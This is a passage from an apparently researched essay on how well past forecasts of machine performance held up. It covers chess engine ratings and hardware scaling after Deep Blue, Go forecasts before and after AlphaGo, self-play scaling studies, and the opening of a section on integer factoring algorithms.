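The best defence of these forecasts is that too many came close for luck to be a good explanation, especially when the 1957 forecast was off by 30 years. The forecasts from Levy's graph, Berliner, Hsu and Kaufman, and the survey's median, were all within four years of 1997. Thompson (1990), in *ComputerChess History*, also wrote that the goal was "in sight", and the editors of the book he was introducing expected it to take a few more years. On 10 May 1997, the day before the last game, Traub (1997), in *Deep Blue*, recalled that predictions had been for the late 1990s.

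The listed forecasts were less independent than they appear, though. The forecasters knew each other, went to the same tournaments and watched the same few programs improve. Many relied on the figure of about 200 points per ply. If that figure was too high for deep searches, all their dates would have been too early. The dates from Levy's graph, Berliner, Hsu and Kaufman were all early.

They also made their forecasts late, when there was less room for error. Levy's graph predicted a computer win in eight years, and it took 11. Berliner predicted four years, and it took eight. The Deep Thought team's 1990 article suggested that two years might be enough, and it took nearly seven, or almost three and a half times as long. That is not much better than Simon and Newell's forecast of ten years, which was off by a factor of four. The comparison is a little unfair to the Deep Thought team, since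 "perhaps as soon as" describes an early date rather than the most likely one.

Moravec's method was more independent because it compared computers with the human brain instead of with earlier chess programs. By his estimate, machines reached the champion's level with about 3% of a human's processing power. A forecast that assumed they would need 100% would have allowed for five more doublings and been more than seven years late. Moravec explained the gap by suggesting that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at only 3% efficiency. That is plausible, but he chose the figure after the match.

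## Chess engines since 1997: how much strength came from hardware

After Deep Blue's win in 1997, chess engines kept improving on ordinary PCs. Forecasters in the 1980s had assumed that each increase in speed brings a predictable gain in rating. Experimenters can now test this assumption because many old engines still run, so they can vary the hardware and the engine separately.

### What the rating lists measure

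The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played engines against each other on standard machines from 1984 to 2023. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) gives the time limit as 40 moves in two hours. The last list is based on 164,540 games by 440 computers (Sandin, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, 2023). CCRL, a group of volunteer testers, plays faster games. The testers adjust thinking times to match one reference processor, the Intel i7-4770K, according to Banks (2026) in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*.

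The SSDF and CCRL rating scales both differ from the human one. Elo ratings are comparable only between players linked by games, either against each other or through shared opponents, and engines now rarely play people in serious games. The SSDF used games against humans to set its level, and according to the Chess Programming Wiki it had to lower all its ratings several times, including by about 70 points in 1989 and by 100 in 2000. Ratings also differ between CCRL's own lists. In September 2026, the engine Stockfish 18 had 4093 points on one list for games from shuffled starting positions and 3829 on another.

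Matches between versions of the same engine exaggerate progress. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of 631 Elo points from version 3 to version 13, but the CCRL list, where engines play many different opponents, showed a gain of 379. Stockfish announced version 18 as up to 46 points stronger than version 17, while a small independent list by SCCT (2026) rated the two versions three points apart, with 73% of their games drawn.

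### Doubling the thinking time

Giving an engine twice as long to search has the same effect as doubling the speed of its machine. In 2016, fastgm's *Doubling of time control* played the engine Komodo 9.3 against itself on one core of an Intel i5-750. In each 3,000-game match, one side had twice as much time as the other. The times below are for a whole game, and both sides also got a small increment after every move.

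| Time per game | Gain in Elo | Average depth with the longer time, in plies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 → 20 seconds | 144 | 17.2 |
| 20 → 40 | 133 | 19.0 |
| 40 → 80 | 112 | 20.6 |
| 80 → 160 | 101 | 22.4 |
| 160 → 320 | 93 | 24.3 |
| 320 → 640 | 73 | 26.2 |
| 640 → 1,280 | 59 | 28.1 |
| 1,280 → 2,560 | 51 | 29.9 |

Each doubling added less strength than the one before, although each added about the same search depth. If self-play exaggerates these gains as much as it did for Stockfish, the last doubling was worth only about 30 points against other engines.

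Stockfish's developers got similar results. According to figures reposted in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), a 1% increase in speed adds 2.10 Elo points in ten-second games and 1.43 in one-minute games. Compounded, those gains come to about 146 and 100 points per doubling of speed. Many people in computer chess use a rule of 50 to 70 points per doubling, which a contributor to *Elo versus speed* traces to Levy and Newborn's 1991 book. The Komodo results suggest that no single number works for both fast and slow games.

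By 2021 the gains were smaller still. *time odds matches* reports 5,000 games in which Stockfish 14 played itself with between one and 16 seconds. The four doublings of time added 37, 35, 15 and 27 points, and in most pairings 75% to 89% of the games were draws.

Draws limit how large an Elo difference can be. If a fraction d of the games are drawn, a player who wins all the others scores 1 − d/2, which corresponds to a lead of

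400 × log10((2 − d) / d)

When 89% of games are drawn, the largest possible lead is 38 points. Stockfish with 16 seconds won about four times as often as it lost against Stockfish with eight, but its lead was only 24 points. A participant in *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches* made the same observation while the games were still running, and noticed that the games all seemed to start with a quiet first move, 1.a3 or 1.b3, which may have led to more draws. Sharper openings would produce more decisive games and larger gains from the same increase in speed.

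### New engines on old machines, and the reverse

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed running a champion engine from 1995 and a current one on both old and new hardware. This experiment would show whether newer engines are better on any machine or only on fast ones. Michael Hippke's tests cover parts of this design.

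*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) simulated 10,000 matches among Stockfish 8, slower versions of it, and older engines. "Hardware overhang" means that existing machines could do much more if better software were available. When slowed to the speed of a 100 MHz 486 PC from 1994, Stockfish 8 still reached Kasparov's rating of 2850, though it took a supercomputer to beat him in 1997. Hippke put the largest overhang at slightly more than ten years of progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

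A year later Hippke published a repeatable version, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). It started from Stockfish 8's CCRL rating of 3302 and halved the number of positions searched per move twelve times. Each match had 100 games at first and 1,000 in the second half.

| Positions examined per move | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million → 1.1 million | 24 |
| 1.1 million → 68,000 | 101 |
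| 68,000 → 4,300 | 225 |

The individual results are noisy. If 80% of the games in a 100-game match are draws, the 95% margin of error is about 30 points either way, which is larger than the average loss in the first row. But the overall pattern matches Komodo's.

In this version the engine reached Kasparov's level on a PC from 1997, while real PC engines took until about 2006. The 1997 date doesn't fit Hippke's other numbers very well. On the measured scale, a rating of 2850 corresponds to about 83,000 positions per move. Hippke also lists a 33 MHz 386 processor from 1989 that examined 1,000 positions a second, or 180,000 in a typical three-minute tournament move, so a PC could have matched Kasparov in 1989. The 1997 date is right only if the engine gets a few seconds per move.

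Stockfish's developers, by contrast, estimated that version 11, on a four-core processor, would match the human champion with a thousandth of his time. At the speed Hippke gives for such a processor, that is enough time to search about 1.4 million positions per move. Even the older version 8 would rate above 3200 on Hippke's scale when searching that many. The two estimates differ by over 300 points, so any date for when a PC could first have beaten Kasparov is very uncertain.

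*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) tested Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, on a new machine against a modern version of Stockfish. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games, so the test couldn't measure the gap in strength, because an Elo difference can't be calculated from a score of zero.

Hippke compared Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, released about eight years apart, in games of 30 seconds or less. Version 3 needed 32 times as much computing power to match version 13. Over the same period, processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. Hardware improvements were therefore equivalent to about three doublings of computing power, and software improvements to five.

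The eightfold speed-up added 189 rating points to version 3. Hippke calculated that hardware explained 30% of the progress if the total gain was 631 points, or 50% if it was 379. The 379-point total is probably the better one to use, because the 189 points also seem to come from matches between Stockfish versions.

### Why a regression gave hardware more credit

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) reached a very different conclusion. (Neil Thompson of MIT is not the Ken Thompson who built Belle.) They collected ratings and speeds for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a line to 31 of them. A tenfold increase in computing power went with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling, and computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. They attributed the other 12% to factors such as better algorithms.

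The 88% can't be read as hardware's share of the progress, because software also improved over those 62 years and a regression on computing power alone credits hardware with any software gains that arrived at the same time. Thompson and colleagues defended a causal reading by citing experiments in which more computing power improved results and the large sums people paid for it. Both are evidence that computing power helps, but neither shows how much of the progress it explains.

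The fitted line, rating = 1078 + 242 × log10(positions per second), ranks Stockfish 13 below Deep Blue, although Stockfish was hundreds of points stronger. It gives Deep Blue a rating of about 3090 at 200 million positions a second, and Stockfish about 2990 at 78 million a second on a good 2021 desktop.

Thompson and colleagues also found that the cost of chess machines peaked with Deep Blue and then fell. After 1997 people mostly ran engines on cheap computers, so a forecast that assumed spending would keep rising would have overestimated the hardware.

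### What changed in the software

Engines now search a smaller share of the tree. Komodo gained 1.8 plies from one doubling of speed, so each extra ply multiplied its work by about 1.5, compared with about six in Ken Thompson's time. One reason is late move reductions, in which the engine searches unpromising-looking moves less deeply. Kai Laskos, a regular contributor to the forum where fastgm posted, guessed in *Doubling of time control* that an engine without these reductions would be 100 to 200 points stronger at the same nominal depth. Each ply therefore adds less strength than it did in 1982, but engines search many more plies in the same time.

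Testing also improved. Stockfish is an open-source project, and volunteers lend it computers to play versions with and without each proposed change against each other. A change that makes the engine only 0.24% faster, worth about half a rating point, has an even chance of passing the first test. Ken Thompson's matches had 20 games each, but in a tournament described in *Useful data*, a page from the project's wiki, each version played about 82,600 games to measure the effect of endgame tablebases. Six-piece tables added about 20 points, with a margin of error of two points on each rating.

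Cheap computing made this testing possible, so some of the gain credited to software depends indirectly on hardware. The same is true of training neural networks. Stockfish's announcement of version 19 in September 2026 mentions training on hundreds of billions of positions.

Neural networks became important in chess in 2017, when AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat Stockfish in a match. AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing against itself, and it used more of its computing to judge each position than to search deeply. Networks of this kind ran inefficiently on ordinary processors. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that uses the same approach, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a simulated 1990s PC. Stockfish's developers at first caught up without a network. About two years after the match,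 they estimated that version 11 was 150 rating points stronger than the version that had lost.

In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which programmers had first used in shogi. A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the engine updates the affected part of the network instead of recalculating all of it. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. The developers trained it on evaluations of millions of positions that the engine had searched to moderate depth. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* reported a gain of more than 80 Elo points over 60,000 games. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* put the whole improvement over version 11 at about 130 points. In Komodo's slowest games, gaining that much would have taken more than two doublings of speed.

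Progress looks faster when measured in time saved than in rating points. Stockfish's developers say version 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. The two versions came out about three years apart, so software improvements alone doubled the speed of analysis roughly every 15 months.

### Forecasts of a ceiling

In 2017 Laskos predicted that engines would stop improving at 3700 to 3800 on CCRL's rating scale, 400 to 500 points above the best engines then. At that level, doubling the thinking time would bring no gain, and Komodo would draw every game against itself. He did not say when engines would reach that level, though he guessed that a weak solution of chess was "dozens of years" away.

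Another contributor pointed out in November 2020 that Stockfish 12 was already rated about 3700 on the blitz list and had lost only 13 of 1,390 games. Laskos replied that he would no longer give a general limit, because ratings depend on the openings, the opponents and how draws are counted. He added that even a perfect player could be rated below some imperfect engines. An engine that picks any drawing move from a complete tablebase would draw many games that another engine could win by setting traps.

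Laskos may have abandoned the number too soon. The top rating on the blitz list was 3745 in July 2021 and 3792 in May 2026 (CCRL, 2026), which is still inside his range. But he based that range on a slower CCRL list, and engines on one of the lists for shuffled starting positions have passed 4100. There is also little evidence that extra thinking time has stopped making engines stronger. The forecast is best scored as unclear, with a large target error.

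In 2016 a contributor to fastgm's thread fitted a curve to the Komodo results and got a ceiling 863 points above the ten-second version, only 97 points above the slowest games tested. The ceiling applies to one engine playing itself, so later engines can't test it. Hippke forecast in 2020 that better software would let future engines use the same hardware 100 to 1,000 times better. Neither forecast has a date. At the rate of a sixfold improvement every three years, the lower end of Hippke's range would take about eight years.

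### A back-test from 1997

The following back-test is an original calculation made with hindsight. It fits a straight line to the top SSDF rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 1997, except 1994, for which there is no figure. The line rises by 53 points a year.

| Year | Projected | Actual SSDF leader | Actual minus projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2595 | 2607 | +12 |
| 2006 | 2915 | 2902 | −13 |
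| 2008 | 3021 | 3238 | +217 |
| 2012 | 3235 | 3221 | −14 |
| 2016 | 3448 | 3366 | −82 |
| 2020 | 3661 | 3573 | −88 |
| 2023 | 3821 | 3586 | −235 |

The projection did well for more than 20 years. It was within 15 points in 2000, 2006 and 2012, and within 90 in 2020. The large miss in 2008 came when the SSDF changed machines, and Hippke thinks the jump is partly a quirk of this list. The SSDF's downward corrections make the early ratings less certain, but the series has no 100-point drop in 2000, so the older figures have probably been adjusted to match the later ones.

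The line reaches a rating of 3981 in 2026. The SSDF no longer publishes a list, so the comparison has to use CCRL's lists, where the top blitz engine is 189 points below the projection and the top engine for shuffled positions is 120 points above it. CCRL's blitz ratings also seem to run higher than the SSDF's, by roughly 150 points in 2021, so the real shortfall is probably over 300 points. The trend based on special chess machines, which rose about 50 points a year and reached 2900 in 1997, would give 4350 for 2026, higher than any engine's rating on these lists.

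The later SSDF lists show that the trend of 53 points a year did not come from hardware alone, because ratings kept rising while the association used the same type of machine for years at a time. A forecaster in 1997 could easily have thought otherwise. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the trend worked out to 80 points per doubling, almost the same as the 77 that the Deep Thought team's figures implied.

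- From 2001 to 2007, the top rating on a 1.2 GHz Athlon rose by 226 points.
- From 2008 to 2016, it rose by 128 on a four-core Q6600.
- From 2017 to 2021, it rose by 172 on an eight-core Ryzen 1800X.

These software gains add up to 526 of the 869 rating points added between 2001 and 2021, or 61%. Software's true share was probably higher, since the engines also improved in the two years when the machines changed. If the software had stayed as it was in 2001, the top rating in 2021 would have been 3052 at most, compared with a projection of 3714 and an actual rating of 3578.

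The trend line gave good forecasts because it was fitted to ratings that already included software gains, and because programmers kept finding new gains as extra speed added less strength. Nothing in the data up to 1997 guaranteed that they would, or suggested that progress would slow after 2020. That slowdown partly reflects how hard it is to gain rating points when most games between the best engines are draws.

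## Go: forecasts overtaken by new methods

Most of the dates forecast for checkers and chess were too early, but the largest errors for Go were dates that were too late. In 1997 an astrophysicist thought computers might need another hundred years to beat the best human players, and in 2014 a leading programmer guessed ten. A program did it in March 2016, about 19 years after the first forecast and two years after the second.

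In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Amateur ranks rise from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have separate dan ranks, from 1 to 9. A weaker player usually gets a handicap of extra stones at the start, roughly one for each amateur rank between the players.

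### Why alpha-beta search failed

Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, gave two reasons why the method that worked for chess failed at Go. The first is that a Go player can have more than 250 choices a turn, compared with about 40 in chess. Even an ideal alpha-beta search of Go does about 16 times as much work (the square root of 250) for each extra ply. Searching one ply deeper in the same time therefore requires four doublings of computing power, which take six years at 18 months each, compared with nearly four years in chess.

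The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) estimated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half per move to look 14 plies ahead. Cutting this to three minutes takes 18 doublings of computing speed, so faster hardware alone would have made such a search practical in about 2024.

The second reason is that judging a Go position takes a lot of computation. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a reasonable estimate of who is ahead. In Go, a group of stones counts only if the opponent cannot capture it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, estimated that determining whether one group can be captured could take a search of 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions. A typical game can have more than ten such groups at once, and they affect each other.

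Programmers therefore relied on hand-written knowledge. In 1997 David Fotland's program, The Many Faces of Go, recognised about 1,100 patterns and considered only five or ten moves a turn. Such programs gained little from faster machines. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processor power had little effect from about 2000 to 2006. Ken Thompson had given forecasters a relation between speed and strength to extrapolate for chess, but they had none for Go.

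### A hundred years, or many decades

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, gave the hundred-year forecast to the New York Times and added that it might take even longer. He argued that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. His description of the programs was fair, but it wasn't evidence of how fast they would improve.

The programs' strength was also hard to measure. The website computer-go.info rates the best programs of 1997 at about 1 kyu, but handicap games against trainee professionals that year suggest about 6 kyu. People who studied a program's weaknesses could beat it at much larger handicaps than either rating implied. *Human-Computer Go Challenges*, on computer-go.info, records that Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur, gave the program Handtalk 20 stones in 1998 and won. The same year, Martin Müller gave The Many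 Faces of Go 29 stones and won, a game he analysed in *Two Representative Computer Go Games*.

In 2001 Jonathan Schaeffer, citing Müller, wrote that a world-championship-calibre Go program would take "many decades" of research and development. He noted that Fotland had identified more than 50 major components of a strong program, few of them easy to write, and that the weakest component would limit the program's overall strength. Leading programmers also rarely published their methods. This reasoning was sound for hand-written programs, but the forecast failed because programmers switched to new methods.

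### Monte Carlo tree search

Programs using the first new method play random moves for both sides until the game ends, and repeat this many times, so they don't need to judge positions. If a program wins 73% of the random games that follow move A and only 54% of those that follow move B, A is probably better. Researchers began applying this idea seriously to Go around 2005. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a way to combine it with a growing search tree, and a French team developed a closely related method at about the same time.

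Monte Carlo tree search repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows promising moves down the tree to a position at the edge.
2. It plays a random game from there to the end.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position on the path.
4. It adds a new position to the tree.

The first step has to balance moves that have done well against moves with few trials. The 2006 method picks the move with the highest value of

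w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where w is the number of wins after that move, n the number of trials, N the total trials at that position, and c a constant. Suppose c is 1, move A has won 54 of 90 trials and move B five of ten. A scores 0.60 + 0.23 = 0.83, and B scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the program tries B next. As B's trials accumulate, its bonus shrinks, and the search returns to A unless B starts winning more often.

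The search tree grows deepest where the good moves are, so a large number of legal moves does less harm than in alpha-beta search. More computing power now helped too, because programs could play more random games. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that doubling the computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, enough for a program to beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65% of the time. The gains were smaller at higher levels.

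Hardware still mattered less than the quality of the program. At the 2010 Computer Olympiad, a program on eight cores came first, one on 150 came fourth and one on 100 came last, according to Game AI Forum's *15th Computer Olympiad, Go*.

### Hsu's ten years by brute force

By 2007, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* had already reported that the new method could take on strong human players. Hsu nevertheless proposed to beat the best humans within ten years using Deep Blue's approach. His forecast set out the hardware calculation more fully than any other Go forecast here.

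Hsu began with the size of the search tree, arguing that adding null-move pruning to alpha-beta search would cut the effective number of choices per turn to about its fourth root. In null-move pruning, the program checks whether a player would still be well ahead after passing, and if so it stops searching that line. With 200 choices a turn, a 12-ply search would then cover 200^3, or eight million, positions, which a machine as fast as Deep Blue could easily handle.

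Judging each of those positions might take up to a million more, provided the program could store and reuse its results for separate parts of the board. The machine therefore had to be about a million times as fast as Deep Blue. Hsu expected this to come from three sources:

- A single modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue.
- Combining 480 such chips would give another factor of 100.
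- Ten years of Moore's law would give a third factor of 100, which implies a doubling time of 18 months.

Hsu predicted the date correctly, but nobody built the machine he described. AlphaGo, the program that won in 2016, examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, and so more than a billion times fewer than Hsu's machine would have. His forecast was far off about the algorithm, but the date held because better methods arrived in time to replace the hardware he was counting on.

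### The bet on amateur-level play

A forecast about a lower level of play was more accurate. In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1 dan and when one would beat the world champion. John Tromp, a 1-kyu player, thought the answers were too optimistic and bet Cook $1,000 that he would not lose a ten-game match to a program before 2011.

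They played in December 2010, after agreeing on a shorter match and a $5,000 limit on the hardware. Tromp beat The Many Faces of Go 4–0. In a rematch in January 2012, he lost 3–1 to a program called Zen, running on a 12-core machine (*Computers are very good at the game of Go*, 2012).

Tromp was right by about a year, but his result depended on details that nobody could have predicted from hardware trends. Zen had reached 3 dan on the KGS Go server in 2009, a higher rank than Tromp's, but its author did not enter it in the 2010 match. Tromp had also improved to 2 dan since making the bet, so a program had to be stronger to beat him.

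### Program strength before AlphaGo

The table below combines one server rating with results from games against professionals. Following computer-go.info, it treats a 9-dan professional as 9 dan on the amateur scale, counts each professional rank as a third of a stone, and counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½ ranks.

| Year | Evidence | Approximate strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Handtalk won two of three games against trainees, with 11 stones | 6 kyu |
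| 2008 | MoGo beat an 8-dan professional, with 9 stones | 1 kyu |
| 2009 | Zen's rating on KGS | 3 dan |
| 2010 | Zen beat a 4-dan professional, with 6 stones | 2 dan |
| 2011 | Zen beat a 6-dan professional, with 5 stones | 3 to 4 dan |
| 2012 | Zen beat a 9-dan professional, with 4 stones | 5 to 6 dan |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone and Zen won one of two games against a 9-dan professional, with 4 stones | 5 to 6 dan |
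| 2014 | Crazy Stone beat a 9-dan professional, with 4 stones | 5 to 6 dan |
| 2015 | DolBaram beat a 9-dan professional, with 4 stones | 5 to 6 dan |

Most of these estimates rest on one or two games, and the hardware ranged from small clusters to MoGo's 800-node supercomputer. It is still fairly clear that progress was fast until 2012 and that there was little visible improvement over the next three years.

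Forecasts differed depending on when they were made. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, author of the Go program Aya, extended the recent trend and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years. In 2014, during the slowdown, Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone, guessed "maybe ten years" and added that he didn't like making predictions. Crazy Stone had just won with a four-stone handicap, so his guess implied progress of about a third of a stone a year.

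In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues also noticed the slowdown. They hoped to strengthen Monte Carlo search by adding small amounts of Go knowledge to the random games, and thought programs would "eventually" match the best humans.

Five months later, Müller wrote in *Martin's Computer Go Adventures* that neural networks had become very good at predicting human moves and were very promising for improving Monte Carlo programs. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, said that superhuman Go programs were at most five years away.

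| Made | Forecaster | Predicted date | Error, from March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hut | about 2097 or later | at least 81 years late |
| 2001 | Schaeffer, after Müller | after "many decades" | late, probably by 15 years or more |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | by 2017 | right |
| 2011 | Yamashita | 2015 | 1 year early |
| 2014 | Coulom | about 2024 | 8 years late |
| 2014 | Schaeffer and colleagues | "eventually" | no date to score |
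| 2015 | Bowling | by 2020 | right |

### AlphaGo's two networks

AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, kept the tree search but added neural networks to guide it. Silver and Hassabis (2016) described the training in *AlphaGo*. First, a policy network learned to predict the next move from 30 million moves in games by human experts. It was right 57% of the time, compared with a previous record of 44%. The network then played thousands of games against versions of itself and adjusted to favour moves that led to wins. Finally, the team used these games to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

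The networks addressed two problems that had made alpha-beta search ineffective in Go. The policy network narrowed the search to a few plausible moves, and the value network evaluated positions without playing to the end of the game. AlphaGo combined the networks' outputs with the results of simulated games.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games, though Fan won two of the five faster, informal games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, 4–1. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0.

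AlphaGo needed less hardware to play as it improved. The version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), although another computer-go.info page lists 48 GPUs. DeepMind later reported using 48 of Google's own AI chips against Lee and a single machine with four against Ke. Chip counts are only a rough guide because the chips differ, but the strongest version did not need the largest cluster.

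The date of the milestone is slightly uncertain. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017 because Ke was the top-ranked player. She also notes that a version announced in October 2017, trained only by self-play, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke. Using 2017 changes the forecast errors by about a year, and Hsu's and Bowling's forecasts are still correct.

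In a 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when a program would meet a harder target, beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as a top human plays. The median answer was about 18 years, or roughly 2034.

### Whether 2016 broke the trend

Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had expected to wait at least another ten years, and some commentators concluded that AlphaGo was a decade ahead of the trend. The ten-year figure came from a few individual opinions, including Coulom's. The strength estimates above give a less dramatic answer, but it depends heavily on which years go into the trend:

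- Starting from Zen's level in 2012 and adding one dan a year, close to the rate Grace found for Zen, gives 9 dan in late 2015.
- A straight line through the estimates for 2008 to 2015 rises by about 0.75 dan a year and reaches 9 dan in 2018.
- A line from 1997 to 2015 reaches it in 2021.
- The estimates for 2012 to 2015 alone are flat and never reach it.

AlphaGo's win over Lee falls between the first two dates. It came about two years before the date projected by the second line, a modest error for a trend based on so few games.

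The jump looks much larger when AlphaGo is compared with other programs of the time. On a single machine, it won all but one of about 500 games against them, which corresponds to a lead of more than 1,000 Elo points. It also beat them after giving them four free moves, a four-stone handicap worth more than five years of progress at 0.75 dan a year. Some rivals were already catching up because they had started using neural networks too. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, November 2015) describes one such program, from Facebook, which had gained two or three dan in a few months. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016.

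Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued that AlphaGo's hardware explained much of its lead. The largest version used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program was known to have used. DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while many rival programs had only one or two developers. Brundage thought a fair comparison would adjust for hardware, team size and the large set of human games used in training.

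DeepMind's own tests provide a check on the argument about hardware. AlphaGo's rating was about 2,200 with one GPU, 2,890 with eight and 3,170 with 280. The 280-GPU version led Crazy Stone, rated about 1,930, by 1,240 points. Going from eight GPUs to 280 added 280 points, or 23% of that lead, while going from one to 280 added 970 points, or 78%.

The right share is probably nearer the lower figure. The one-GPU version still had 48 ordinary processors, so a single GPU running the networks may have held the rest of the system back. Returns to hardware also fell, to only about 55 points per doubling beyond eight GPUs. Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, concluded from the same tests that exponential growth in hardware gave linear growth in rating at best. At 100 points per doubling, an older program would have needed about ten doublings to gain 970 points, and each doubling would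 probably have added less than the one before.

The policy network could beat leading Go programs without any search, which is the best evidence that the networks mattered. Choosing a move this way takes very little computing, so the result can't be due to a large cluster.

Training the networks, however, took a lot of computing, which a comparison of hardware during play leaves out. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the computing used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year, reaching 300,000 times its starting level with the self-play version of AlphaGo. Most of the growth came from researchers paying to use more chips in parallel, so a forecast based on the price of hardware would have missed it.

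Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, accepted that most of AlphaGo's components already existed but thought this made the result more worrying. In a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, he argued that a small amount of new technology was enough to break the trend in playing strength. The page also raises the question of whether progress was sudden inside DeepMind. If it was gradual there, the public jump came partly from a well-funded team working in private.

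Other teams' later results suggest that the methods mattered more than the cluster. In late 2016, Zen ran on one server with four GPUs and won one of three even games against Cho Chikun, a 9-dan professional past his best. A year earlier, the best programs had still needed a handicap of about four stones against top professionals. In March 2017, Zen beat one of the three leading players it met at a world championship. These teams could read DeepMind's published methods, so their progress doesn't show how long they would have taken without them.

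The evidence therefore partly supports both sides. The date was only slightly earlier than a reasonable trend implied, but the trend continued because of a new method and a much larger effort. With the older methods, the slowdown after 2012 might have lasted for years.

### Whether strength now scales predictably

Once programs learned by self-play, researchers could measure how strength depends on computing power in both training and play. In 2021 Andy Jones did this for Hex, using the AlphaZero method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On each board, the best rating rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training computation until play was close to perfect. Before that point, a program with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games.

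Jones also found that a program with ten times as much training could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. A forecast that counts only the computing power used during a game could therefore be wrong by a large factor.

The curves for small boards predicted those for larger ones. Adding one row and one column multiplied the training needed for near-perfect play by about seven, while the number of arrangements grew 14-million-fold from 7 × 7 to 8 × 8. The number of arrangements is therefore a very poor guide to how much training a program needs to play well, although proving the result of the game is a different task.

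Later work gives mixed support. Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago in 2022. In late 2024 they reported that in some other games, larger networks stopped improving or became worse. They linked this to training data with unusually many endgame positions, because the larger networks fit those positions at the expense of more important ones early in the game. A forecaster would need to test the relation in each new game before using it to predict a date.

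## Factoring and time-lock puzzles: forecasts outside board games

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. Forecasts about factoring have an exact target, because anyone can check an answer with one multiplication. They also matter in practice, because each user of the RSA encryption system publishes the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read that user's messages.

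Starting in 1991, the company founded by RSA's inventors published products of this kind as public challenges. Some are named for their number of decimal digits and others for their number of bits, so RSA-260 has 260 digits, while RSA-896 has 896 bits, or 270 digits. A 1,024-bit number has 309 digits.

### How factoring becomes a search

The obvious way to factor a number N is to try one divisor after another. If N is a 129-digit product of two primes of similar length, that could take about 10^64 divisions. Faster methods look for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. N then divides (x − y)(x + y), and at least half the time x − y shares a factor with N other than 1 or N itself.

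When N = 1,649, dividing 41² by N leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² by N leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, x is 114 and y is 80. Their difference, 34, shares the factor 17 with 1,649, which is 17 × 97.

The quadratic sieve does this on a large scale. It collects remainders that split entirely into small primes, as 32 and 200 do, until some of them must multiply to a square. It then solves a huge system of equations to find which ones. Many computers can share the work of collecting remainders, but solving the equations is much harder to share. The number field sieve works the same way with smaller numbers, which are more likely to split into small primes.

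Brent (2000), in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms*, gives the growth in running time for both methods. With the usual constant for numbers of no special form, the formulas are

quadratic sieve: exp(√(ln N × ln ln N))

number field sieve: exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

| Increase in size | Extra work, quadratic sieve | Extra work, number field sieve |
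|---|---|---|
| 130 to 140 digits | 6 times | 4 times |
| 250 to 260 digits | 4 times | 2.6 times |
| 512 to 1,024 bits | 6.6 billion times | 7.5 million times |

Both formulas leave out a term that changes slowly with N, so they are most reliable for extrapolating between numbers of similar length. From a 116-digit factorization, researchers predicted that factoring a 120-digit number would take 950 MIPS-years, and it took 825. One MIPS-year is a year's work at a million instructions per second.

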